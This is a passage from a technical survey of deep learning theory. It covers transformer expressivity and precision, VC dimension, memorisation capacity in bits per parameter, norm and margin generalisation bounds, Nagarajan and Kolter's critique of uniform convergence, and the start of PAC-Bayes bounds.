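More layers can also supply serial steps. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so its depth can grow with the input while its number of parameters stays the same. About log n loops are enough for the permutation problem, since each round of pairing needs only a fixed number of layers. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) proved in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that transformers with log n loops and logarithmic precision can solve exactly the problems in TC1, the counterpart of TC0 with depth proportional to log n, if the input is padded with blank tokens.

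Padding the input with blank tokens lets a transformer do more work in parallel. Attention compares about n² pairs of positions in an input of length n, whereas a TC0 circuit may have n³ gates or more. With polynomially many blank tokens, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve exactly the problems in TC0. If it generated that many tokens instead, it could solve the problems in P. Each generated token can depend on the one before it, whereas the layers process all the blank tokens in parallel.

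Svete and colleagues also found that, with enough padding, softmax and average hard attention are equally powerful, and neither extra width nor precision beyond log n bits adds power. Depth and the choice between constant and growing precision do matter. With constant precision, the classes become AC0 for a fixed number of layers and AC1 for log n loops, provided the vectors are wide enough to tell the positions apart. AC1 contains NC1, so even a constant-precision transformer can compose permutations if it loops log n times.

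Practical models often round numbers to 16 or even 8 bits, whatever the length of the input. How much this limits them depends on the rest of the design. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) studies models that process the input in one stack of layers and generate the output in another, with fixed precision and no information about positions. When such a model adds up many equal numbers, the total eventually grows so large that rounding cancels each further addition. The model can therefore count tokens only up to a fixed limit. It can recognise a string with exactly five a's, but it cannot tell in general whether a string has more a's than b's. Generating tokens does not help, because an endless output eventually repeats a cycle in which no token occurs twice.

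Larger models can make up for low precision. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) construct a softmax transformer that uses chain of thought to simulate any Turing machine up to a chosen number of steps. Its depth and width grow with the logarithm of that number. The construction spreads the binary digits of each position over many components of a vector, so no single component needs high precision. It still works when rounded to a common 16-bit format, until the context, the text the model can draw on, reaches about 10³⁸ tokens.

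### What training finds

All these theorems are about what some setting of the weights can compute, and training may not find that setting. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient descent does find one in a simple case, where a one-layer transformer with softmax attention is trained on short chains of instructions with the intermediate states written out. The trained model solves NC1-complete state-tracking problems, including tracking permutations of five objects.

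How well the learned method works on longer chains depends on the type of instruction. With rotations, exactly one instruction takes an object from any given place to any other, and the model can handle chains much longer than those in its training data. With arbitrary permutations, many instructions move an object from one given place to another, so attention is less focused on the relevant step, and the proof guarantees success only on chains a constant factor longer than the training ones. Each round of further training on the model's own solutions can double the length it handles. Experiments with rotations of six places and permutations of five objects agreed with the theory.

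Brösamle and Eckstein tested their theory by training small transformers to imitate a search algorithm that solves Sudoku puzzles by trial and error. The models failed once the chain of thought grew too long, but models of the same size solved very hard puzzles when they regularly replaced their working with a short summary. Larger models also did better on long chains. Going from 16-bit to 32-bit precision made almost no difference, although earlier theorems suggested that precision was the limiting factor. Brösamle and Eckstein caution that their results overestimate what training achieves on some tasks. For example, a transformer of logarithmic depth can, with the right weights, recognise any regular language (the kind of problem a machine with a fixed number of states can solve), but transformers are hard to train on such problems.

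## Parameter count, memorisation and the VC dimension

The theorems about transformers concern problems that follow a rule. Expressive capacity can also mean the ability to memorise answers that follow no rule. The usual measure of this ability is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970.

The VC dimension applies to classes of functions that output yes or no. Such a class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling the points yes or no, some function in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

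A straight line in the plane can classify points by labelling those on one side yes and those on the other no. Three points at the corners of a triangle have 2³ = 8 possible labellings, and some line produces each of them. No set of four points has a line for every labelling. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, a line cannot separate it from all three. If the four points form a convex quadrilateral, a line cannot separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3.

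A line has three parameters, two weights and a constant, which matches its VC dimension of three. But the VC dimension can be very different from the number of parameters. The rule "yes if sin(θx) > 0" has a single parameter, and its VC dimension is infinite. With the right θ, the rule can produce any labelling of any number of well-chosen points, because the digits of θ can encode the labels.

### From shattering to a generalisation bound

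The bound for finite classes doesn't apply to lines, because there are infinitely many of them. But on any given set of points, many lines produce the same labels. Lines can label 1,000 points in at most 999,002 of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible ways. In general, a class with VC dimension v can label m ≥ v points in at most (em/v)^v ways. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017) accordingly describes the VC dimension as the logarithm of a class's "intrinsic" size.

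Vapnik's bound counts labellings instead of functions. The proof compares the training sample with a second sample of the same size, so it counts the labellings of 2m points. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, and leaving out a negligible 1/m, every function in the class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[ (v(ln(2m/v) + 1) + ln(4/δ)) / m ]

For lines in the plane, with δ = 0.05, the complexity term is 0.16 for 1,000 examples and 0.028 for 50,000. With fewer than about 2.7 training examples for each unit of VC dimension, the term exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

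### The VC dimension of ReLU networks

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, worked out how the VC dimension of ReLU networks grows. If v(W, L) is the largest VC dimension of any such network with W weights and L layers, then

c · WL log(W/L) ≤ v(W, L) ≤ C · WL log W

where c and C are constants. For networks of practical shapes, the two sides differ only by a constant factor.

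The lower bound comes from a network that stores labels in the binary digits of its weights. Suppose each point is a pair (i, j), with i from 1 to 10,000 and j from 1 to 10. The network has one weight for each i, and the ten binary digits of that weight are the labels of the ten points that share i. The first layer selects the weight, and later layers extract its digits until they reach the jth. This network shatters 100,000 points with 10,322 parameters and 53 layers. Extracting more digits takes more layers, which is how depth raises the VC dimension. Depth has no comparable effect in networks whose units output only 0 or 1, where the VC dimension grows as W log W.

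The VC bound is far too loose to be useful for ordinary image classifiers. The smallest network that Zhang and colleagues trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 had one hidden layer of 512 units. A two-class version would have about 1.2 million weights, and the explicit form of Bartlett and colleagues' upper limit puts its VC dimension at no more than about 38 million. If the VC dimension is anywhere near that figure, the network may be able to produce all 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ labellings of 100,000 points. The complexity term then takes its largest value, √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, and the bound is vacuous. The formula would need about 100 million images to guarantee anything.

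The random-label experiment shows that the true VC dimension is too large to give a useful bound. The figure of 38 million doesn't establish this on its own, because it is only an upper limit.

### Training on random labels

The small Inception network could memorise random labels, and Zhang and colleagues got similar results with other networks without changing the learning rate or any other setting.

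| Network on CIFAR-10 | Parameters | Test accuracy with regularisation | Test accuracy without | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 89.1% | 85.8% | 100.0% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 81.2% | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 53.4% | 52.4% | 100.0% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.4% | 50.5% | 99.3% |

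The test accuracies are for networks trained on the true labels, all of which reached at least 99.8 percent training accuracy. Regularisation, meaning measures against overfitting, was weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for both the fully connected and the convolutional networks, plus random cropping of the images for the convolutional ones, Inception and AlexNet. After training on random labels, every network scored about 10 percent on the test images, the same as guessing.

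Zhang and colleagues found that memorising random labels took longer than ordinary training by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and the test error rose steadily towards 90 percent as the share of random labels grew.

ImageNet is a harder test, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. A full-size Inception network fitted 95.2 percent of the random labels and got 0.1 percent of the test images right. With weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, it still fitted 91.2 percent. Regularisation did prevent memorisation in one case, when AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

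Regularisation had more effect on the true ImageNet labels, where test accuracy was 77.8 percent with all the measures and 59.8 percent with none. Training on altered copies of the images accounted for most of the difference, giving 73.0 percent on its own. Even without regularisation, accuracy was far above the 0.1 percent expected from guessing. On CIFAR-10, the choice of architecture mattered much more than regularisation. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation can improve generalisation but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

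The experiment also gives a lower limit on the VC dimension. Dividing the ten categories into two groups of five turns the random labels into random yes-or-no labels. A model class with a VC dimension below 24,000 can produce fewer than one in 10¹⁸ of the possible labellings of 50,000 images, so it would almost certainly fail to fit a random one. Inception did fit the random labels, so as a yes-or-no classifier it must have a VC dimension of at least about 24,000, which makes the complexity term at least 1.08.

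*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) points out that the VC bound is already optimal among bounds that ignore both the data and the training algorithm. Such a bound depends only on the model class and the number of examples, so it has the same value for true and random labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test error is 90 percentage points. A valid bound must be at least that large, so it cannot guarantee a small gap for the true labels. Zhang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to uniform stability, which measures how much a training algorithm's result can change when one example is replaced. Uniform stability does not depend on the labels, so it is the same whether the network learns or memorises.

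When the VC dimension is much larger than the sample size, there are data distributions for which generalisation should be impossible, according to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). These are worst cases, and the test accuracies show that photographs with true labels are not among them.

### Fitting fewer examples than parameters

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any values at any n distinct points in d dimensions. All its units use the same d weights to project the points onto a line, where no two coincide. Each unit has a threshold just before one of the points and outputs zero for all earlier ones. The output weights can be set from left to right to fit one point at a time, because each new unit leaves the network's outputs at earlier points unchanged. The CIFAR-10 images in the experiment had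 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, so 102,352 weights are enough to fit all 50,000 images, or about two per image.

Standard training uses parameters much less efficiently. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, trained networks on larger and larger samples until they could no longer fit every example. The largest sample a training procedure can fit is its effective model complexity (EMC), a measure Nakkiran and colleagues introduced in their work on double descent. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues checked that each run had reached a minimum of the loss and repeated failed runs three times with new random starting weights.

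On 20 million synthetic photographs with random labels, the networks could fit far fewer images than they had parameters, although the number they could fit grew roughly in proportion to the parameter count. With true labels, convolutional networks could fit more images than they had parameters, while fully connected networks could not. The more images a network could fit with true labels than with random ones, the smaller its generalisation gap tended to be, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for fully connected ones.

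### Measuring capacity in bits

The number of examples a network can memorise depends on how much information each label carries. A random yes-or-no label carries one bit, and a random choice among ten categories carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. The small Inception network stored about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per parameter, when it fitted 50,000 random ten-category labels. It fitted every label, so its capacity may be much higher.

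Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, looked for the limit on how much language models can memorise. A language model assigns a probability p(x) to any text x, and a compression program can use these probabilities to store x in about −log₂ p(x) bits. Training on x usually reduces this number. Some of the reduction may come from memorising x, and some from learning the language x is written in.

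To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model that stands in for the true source of the text. In practice, this is a stronger model trained on much more text of the same kind. They define

unintended memorisation of x = max{ 0, −log₂ p_ref(x) + log₂ p(x) }

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the unintended memorisation is 50 bits. Any saving that the reference model also achieves counts as generalisation. For example, a model that correctly completes "2 + 2 =" has not necessarily memorised a document containing that sum.

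The reference is only an approximation for real text, so Morris and colleagues measured capacity using strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a string carries exactly 704. Because no string contains information about another, the model cannot generalise, and every bit it saves must come from memorisation.

Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style transformers with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters from scratch for a million steps. As the number of strings grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at an amount proportional to the number of parameters. This maximum averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in bf16, a 16-bit number format, and 3.83 for those trained in fp32, a 32-bit format. They summarise the result as about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can store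 about 5,100 of the strings. Doubling the precision increased the amount stored by only 9 percent, so most of the extra bits in each weight stored nothing. The figures are lower limits on what the weights could hold, because gradient descent may miss weights that store more.

### Text that exceeds a model's capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, after removing duplicates. Unintended memorisation rose with the size of the training set until it filled the model's capacity, then fell as the model began to generalise. Double descent in test loss began when the information in the dataset exceeded the model's capacity. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to save space by using what the passages have in common.

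They also gave the models the first 32 tokens of a passage and checked whether they could reproduce the rest. With very small training sets, the models reproduced every training passage. With large ones, they reproduced training passages hardly more often than passages outside the training set, so generalisation explains almost all of the passages they reproduced. Larger training sets also made it harder to tell from a model's loss on a passage whether the passage had been in its training set. A formula fitted to small models, based on the ratio of capacity to dataset size, closely predicted how well this test would work for models with 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

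Large language models are usually trained far beyond this point. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store an average of about 0.002 bits per token. But memorisation is uneven. In their experiments, the models memorised more of the passages that contained rare tokens, such as words in foreign scripts.

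### Facts, labels and adapters

Capacity is lower when measured with facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. The employer determined the place of work, and the researchers drew the other attributes at random from fixed lists. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so a birth date carries 16 bits, and the attributes together carry about 47. They used the accuracy of a model's predictions to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

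After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, almost regardless of their architecture. After only 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, more than Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

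Junk in the training data also reduced how much useful knowledge the models stored. When seven-eighths of the tokens were junk, the models stored a twentieth as much after 100 exposures as they did without junk. Putting a special token in front of the useful text raised this to half.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the range of results for facts and random strings. Other training tasks give results outside this range. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) applied the random-data method to small transformers trained to give one random label for each four-token input, and measured about 0.785 bits per parameter.

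Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, again used random strings and obtained 3.95 bits when they trained all the weights of a small language model. They then froze the model and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that modify its existing layers.

| Study | What the model had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
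| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, all weights trained | 3.95 |
| Same | Random strings, adapter on feedforward layers | 3.06 |
| Same | Random strings, adapter on attention layers | 2.03 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, 1,000 exposures | 2 |
| Same | Facts, 100 exposures | 1 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per input | 0.785 |

The studies count different things. Morris and colleagues count every bit saved on an exact string, while Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that the model has seen in many different wordings and can use to answer questions. The length of training also affects the result. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the figure for the whole model was 3.04 bits after 16,000 steps and reached 3.95 only after 256,000.

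The position of the parameters can matter as much as their number. The two adapters in the table each have about 37,000 parameters, but the one on the feedforward layers stored about 1.5 times as much information as the other. Tan and colleagues also attached a larger adapter to a frozen network with random weights, where it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter. The random network's outputs were so small that it could not give any token a probability above about 2 percent. Adding one trainable parameter to rescale the outputs raised the amount stored to 3.23 bits per parameter.

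### What a parameter count limits

A network with W parameters of b bits each can store at most Wb bits, and none of the trained transformers in these studies stored more than about 4 bits per parameter on average. Parameter count therefore limits how much a network can memorise about its training data, but does not determine how much it memorises. Song and Ye's transformers often learned the rule behind an arithmetic task straight away, even when they had enough capacity to memorise all the training examples.

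Tan and colleagues measured how much of an adapter's capacity an ordinary task uses. They trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 three-digit additions. At 2 bits per parameter, roughly what they had measured for similar adapters, it could hold more than 4 million bits. They estimated how much it had stored about these particular sums by comparing how well it compressed their answers with how well it compressed the answers to new sums, correcting for differences in difficulty. After training on the correct answers, the adapter got about 95 percent of new sums right and had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples. An adapter trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for its own correct answers, reached about the same accuracy and stored 57 bits.

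## The size of the weights: Rademacher complexity, norms and margins

The VC dimension covers every setting of a network's weights, however large. Networks with small weights form a more limited class, because their outputs can change only gradually as the input changes. Rademacher complexity takes the size of the weights into account.

### Matching random signs

Take a sample of inputs x₁, …, xₘ and toss a fair coin for each one to get a sign εᵢ, either +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class H is the average, over the coin tosses, of the best match that any function in the class achieves:

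R(H) = average over ε of sup { (1/m) Σᵢ εᵢh(xᵢ) : h in H }

The Rademacher complexity of a class with a single function is 0, because the function's matches and mismatches with random labels cancel out on average. It is 1 for a class of functions with outputs of +1 and −1 that can produce every labelling of the sample. Training on random labels roughly measures this complexity. The small Inception network fitted 50,000 random labels, so its Rademacher complexity on those images is close to 1 when it is used as a yes-or-no classifier.

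For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

test loss ≤ training loss + 2R(losses) + 3√[ ln(2/δ) / 2m ]

where R(losses) is the Rademacher complexity of the functions' losses on the sample. If the class can fit any labels, the middle term is 1 and the bound is vacuous. But the complexity depends on the size of the outputs, so limiting the weights can reduce it.

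Linear functions h(x) = w·x show how. Suppose the length of w, its norm ‖w‖, is at most B. The best match for given signs comes from pointing w in the direction of Σ εᵢxᵢ, which gives (B/m)‖Σ εᵢxᵢ‖. The squared length of that sum is Σ‖xᵢ‖² plus cross terms that average to zero over the coin tosses. If no input is longer than r, it follows that

R(H) ≤ (B/m) √(Σ‖xᵢ‖²) ≤ Br/√m

The bound depends only on the length of the weight vector, the length of the inputs and the number of examples, not on the number of parameters.

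### Why weights and margins go together

A linear classifier uses only the sign of w·x, so multiplying w by ten changes its norm but none of the predictions. The margin measures how decisively a classifier gets an example right, and is negative when the classifier gets it wrong. With labels y of +1 and −1, the margin is y(w·x). With more than two classes, it is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

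To bring margins into the bound, theorists replace the error with the ramp loss, which is 1 for margins of zero or less and falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of γ. Its slope is 1/γ, so the complexity of the losses is at most 1/γ times that of the functions. For linear classifiers and a γ fixed in advance,

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 2Br/(γ√m) + 3√[ ln(2/δ) / 2m ]

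Suppose that w and the inputs have length at most 1, and that all 50,000 training examples have a margin of at least 0.1. With δ = 0.05, the test error is at most 10.8 percent, regardless of how many components the inputs have. Making w ten times as long also makes the margins ten times as large, but the guarantee stays the same because it depends on the margin divided by the norm of w. This ratio is an example's distance from the decision boundary, which does not change when w is rescaled.

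In a ReLU network with L layers and no biases (added constants), multiplying every weight by c multiplies the outputs and margins by c^L. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that a bound that depends on the margin but not on a norm of the weights would be invalid, because rescaling the weights could make the margins arbitrarily large without changing any prediction.

### The spectrally normalised bound

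The best-known bound of this kind for deep networks comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. For a ReLU network with weight matrices A₁, …, A_L, they define the spectral complexity

R_A = ( ‖A₁‖ × … × ‖A_L‖ ) × [ Σᵢ ( ‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖₍ᵣₒᵥᵥₛ₎ / ‖Aᵢ‖ )^(2/3) ]^(3/2)

and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + Õ( ‖X‖ R_A ln W / (γm) + √[ ln(1/δ) / m ] )

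where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The terms have the following meanings:

- **‖Aᵢ‖** is the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The ReLU never moves two vectors further apart, so the product of the spectral norms limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. This limit is a Lipschitz constant of the network.
- **‖Aᵢ − Mᵢ‖₍ᵣₒᵥᵥₛ₎** adds up the lengths of the rows of Aᵢ − Mᵢ, one row for each unit's incoming weights. The reference matrix Mᵢ is a starting point chosen without looking at the data. Zero is a simple choice. For residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, the identity matrix makes more sense.
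- **The powers 2/3 and 3/2** come from dividing an approximation error among the layers in the best way.
- **‖X‖** is the square root of the sum of the squared input lengths. If every input has length r, then ‖X‖/m equals r/√m, as in the linear case.
- **W** is the largest width in the network, counting the input, and it enters only through logarithms.

Apart from logarithmic factors, the formula doesn't include the number of parameters, but depth still matters because the formula multiplies the layers' spectral norms together. If each of ten layers has a spectral norm of 2, the product is 1,024. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that any Rademacher bound for networks limited only by this product must grow at least in proportion to it.

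They tested the measure by training AlexNet on CIFAR-10 without regularisation. The Lipschitz constant was larger with random labels than with true ones, and it rose along with the generalisation gap during training. The constant kept growing after the gap levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth. The raw margins looked similar for true and random labels. Once divided by the spectral complexity, they were clearly smaller for random labels and largest for MNIST, the easiest dataset.

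The ranking was less convincing on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of photographs in 100 categories. By this measure, CIFAR-100 with its true labels was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, although a network can generalise only from the true labels.

### Path norm and distance from initialisation

A ReLU network can have very different weights and still compute the same function. *Path-SGD* (2015) describes the simplest case, which is multiplying the weights going into a hidden unit by λ > 0 and dividing those coming out by λ. If a unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, then λ = 10 changes them to 10 and 0.1. The sum of their squares rises from 2 to 100.01, but their product is still 1.

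The path norm uses these products. For every path from an input to an output, multiply the weights along it, then add up the absolute values:

path norm = Σ over paths |product of the weights on the path|

Another version adds the squares of the products, and *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* derives it as the smallest value that a certain weight norm takes among all rescaled copies of the network. The number of paths is enormous, but for a network without biases or max-pooling, we can compute the sum of the products' absolute values in a single forward pass by replacing each weight with its absolute value, setting every input to 1 and adding up the outputs.

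The distance from initialisation is the length of the difference between the trained weights and the initial random weights. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) recall their earlier finding that this distance does not grow with width, whereas the length of the weight vector grows with the square root of the width. But rescaling the trained weights generally changes this distance, even when the network still computes the same function.

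| Measure, for a network without biases | One unit: incoming weights × λ, outgoing ÷ λ | One layer × λ, the next ÷ λ | All L layers × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Unchanged | Unchanged | × c^L |
| Length of the weight vector | Changes | Changes | × c |
| Spectral complexity, with Mᵢ = 0 | Changes | Unchanged | × c^L |
| Path norm | Unchanged | Unchanged | × c^L |
| Distance from initialisation | Changes | Changes | Changes |

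Dividing the path norm by the margin therefore gives a quantity that none of these rescalings changes. The path norm also reflects how weights in different layers connect. Suppose one hidden unit has large incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, while another has zero incoming weights and large outgoing weights. The network's output is zero for every input, and its path norm is also zero, but the product of the layers' norms can be arbitrarily large.

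*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015) gave an early bound that multiplied the path norm by 2 to the power of the depth. Later work reduced this factor to roughly the square root of the depth, and Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023), in *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks*, extended the result to networks with biases, pooling and connections that skip layers, though not to attention. This let them calculate the bound for ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained on ImageNet, where it was about 30 orders of magnitude larger than the observed generalisation error. Removing many of the network's weights lowered the bound by up to 13 orders of magnitude, which still left it vacuous. The path norm is also unstable. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that small changes to the training settings could reverse its trend while test error barely changed.

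### Bounds that grow with the sample

A loose bound might still be informative if it fell as the test error fell. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this by training networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST training sets of different sizes. They updated the weights after every example and stopped when 99 percent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10.

Test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, where m is the number of training examples. The distance from initialisation grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m. As a result, the spectral bound and a close relative grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, test error fell by about 63 percent, while the bounds became at least about 4.8 times as large. The bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch of examples.

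Measuring distance from a better starting point would not have helped, because two networks that began with the same weights but were trained on separate datasets also ended up further apart as the datasets grew.

### Restricting the class to what training finds

All the bounds so far rely on uniform convergence, meaning that training error is close to test error for every function in a class at once. The usual way to improve such a bound is to shrink the class. Nagarajan and Kolter took this as far as it can go. Let 𝒮 be any collection of training samples that has a total probability of at least 1 − δ, and let H contain only the functions that the training algorithm produces from samples in 𝒮. The tightest possible two-sided bound is then

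sup { |test error of h − error of h on S| : h in H, S in 𝒮 }

for the best choice of 𝒮. They constructed a problem where even this bound is vacuous.

Each input has two parts. The first, x₁ = 2yu, reveals the label y, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second, x₂, consists of D components of random noise, each with variance 32/D. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which gives

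w₁ = 2mu and w₂ = Σᵢ yᵢx₂ᵢ

The first part contributes 4 to the margin of every example. On a training example, the noise contributes about 32 more, because w₂ contains that example's own noise. On a fresh example, the noise's contribution averages about zero. With 1,000 training examples and a million noise components, the standard deviation of this contribution is about 1, so the classifier gets fewer than one fresh example in 10,000 wrong.

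If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels, the margins become about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets the whole altered sample wrong. The noise is symmetric, so the altered sample is exactly as probable as the original. If δ is at most 1/4, every choice of 𝒮 contains at least one sample together with its altered version. The class H then contains a classifier that has almost no test error but misclassifies every example in a sample in 𝒮, which makes the bound nearly 1.

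The ordinary norm bound fails here too. The weight vector has length about 6√m, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margins are about 36, so the term 2Br/(γ√m) is about 1.9 however many examples there are.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. They moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which again gave a sample as probable as the original. The network misclassified every moved point, even though its error on fresh points was small and fell as the training set grew. They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities around the training data, which hardly affect test error but prevent uniform convergence from explaining generalisation.

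Classical theory holds that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that this does not contradict Nagarajan and Kolter's claim, because the necessity result is not about a particular algorithm on a particular distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter also do not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

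### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, trace the result for the spheres to the constant added to the network's output. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by 1.1 multiplies the output by 1.1, so the sign stays the same. A small constant cannot change the sign at a training point, where the output is far from zero. They prove this for infinitely wide networks, where a large enough constant or enough data can remove the problem. They also confirm the effect of the constant in networks 1,000 units wide. They conclude that the failure arises because only the radius matters in this dataset, and that it does not carry over directly to other datasets. Their analysis does not address the linear example.

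Another reply keeps uniform convergence but applies it to a substitute. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, split the generalisation gap of a trained function h using a second function q:

gap of h = (test error of h − test error of q) + gap of q + (training error of q − training error of h)

If the substitute q behaves much like the classifier h but depends less on the details of the sample, uniform convergence can control the middle term. In one example, the inputs are strings of bits, and the classifier errs only on exact opposites of training strings. The substitute uses the same training strings with the first k bits of each redrawn at random. With 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, redrawing 20 bits of each is enough to cap the expected gap at about 1.4 percentage points. The method needs a suitable substitute, though, and a separate argument that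 it behaves like the original.

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, object that the classifier behind this failure has a low test error and a high error on the altered sample, whereas a guarantee only has to rule out a high test error with a low error on the sample. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof covers only two-sided bounds, but they point out that existing techniques produce two-sided bounds.

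Zhou and colleagues also show how to make uniform convergence work in a linear regression problem with noisy labels and very many irrelevant features. The interpolating function with the smallest norm predicts as well as possible, with a test error equal to the noise variance σ². Two-sided bounds over all functions with at most that norm fail completely. But among functions that interpolate the data and have at most α times the smallest norm, the worst test error approaches α²σ², so a norm 10 percent above the minimum raises the test error by at most 21 percent. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proved a more general bound of this type for linear regression with Gaussian data in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*.

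*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) shows that one-sided uniform convergence also fails when a bound must hold for a whole family of similar problems, both in a linear problem like Nagarajan and Kolter's and in a two-layer network. The paper imposes this condition because the designer of a bound would not know the true distribution in advance.

They nevertheless proved that these models generalise, using a different kind of margin bound. If the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, any classifier whose margin is close to the largest possible has almost no test error, even though part of it memorises the training data. A classifier with half the largest margin may fail completely. Classical margin bounds cannot capture this abrupt change, because halving the margin in the linear bound above only doubles its complexity term.

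## Description length, compression and PAC-Bayes bounds

The bounds in the previous section depend on the size of the weights. Another kind gives each function its own guarantee, which is stronger for functions that can be described in fewer bits. A network with a million parameters can count as simple if a short file is enough to reproduce it.

### A separate allowance for every function

The derivation starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its expected value. Suppose that errors lie between 0 and 1, and that someone picks a function h before seeing the m training examples. The probability that its test error exceeds its training error by t or more is at most

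exp(−2mt²)

This doesn't cover a trained network, because training picks the network for its low error on those same examples. The solution is to make the inequality hold for every function at once, including the one training picks.

Before seeing the data, give each function a weight P(h), so that all the weights add up to at most 1. These weights form the prior. If the total probability of failure may be δ, let h have a share of P(h)δ. Setting exp(−2mt²) equal to P(h)δ and solving for t gives each function its own allowance:

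t(h) = √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ]

The probability that any function at all exceeds its allowance is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every function satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ]

This is the countable-hypothesis bound. It holds for finite or infinite lists of functions, and it covers every network that a computer can store, because stored weights have finite precision. If each function in a finite class H gets the same weight, 1/|H|, the bound matches the earlier one for finite classes, apart from a 2 inside a logarithm.

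Wilson points out that if the prior is a poor guide to which functions will fit the data, the bound is looser but still valid. The prior must not depend on the training examples, but training may use any method.

### Counting bits

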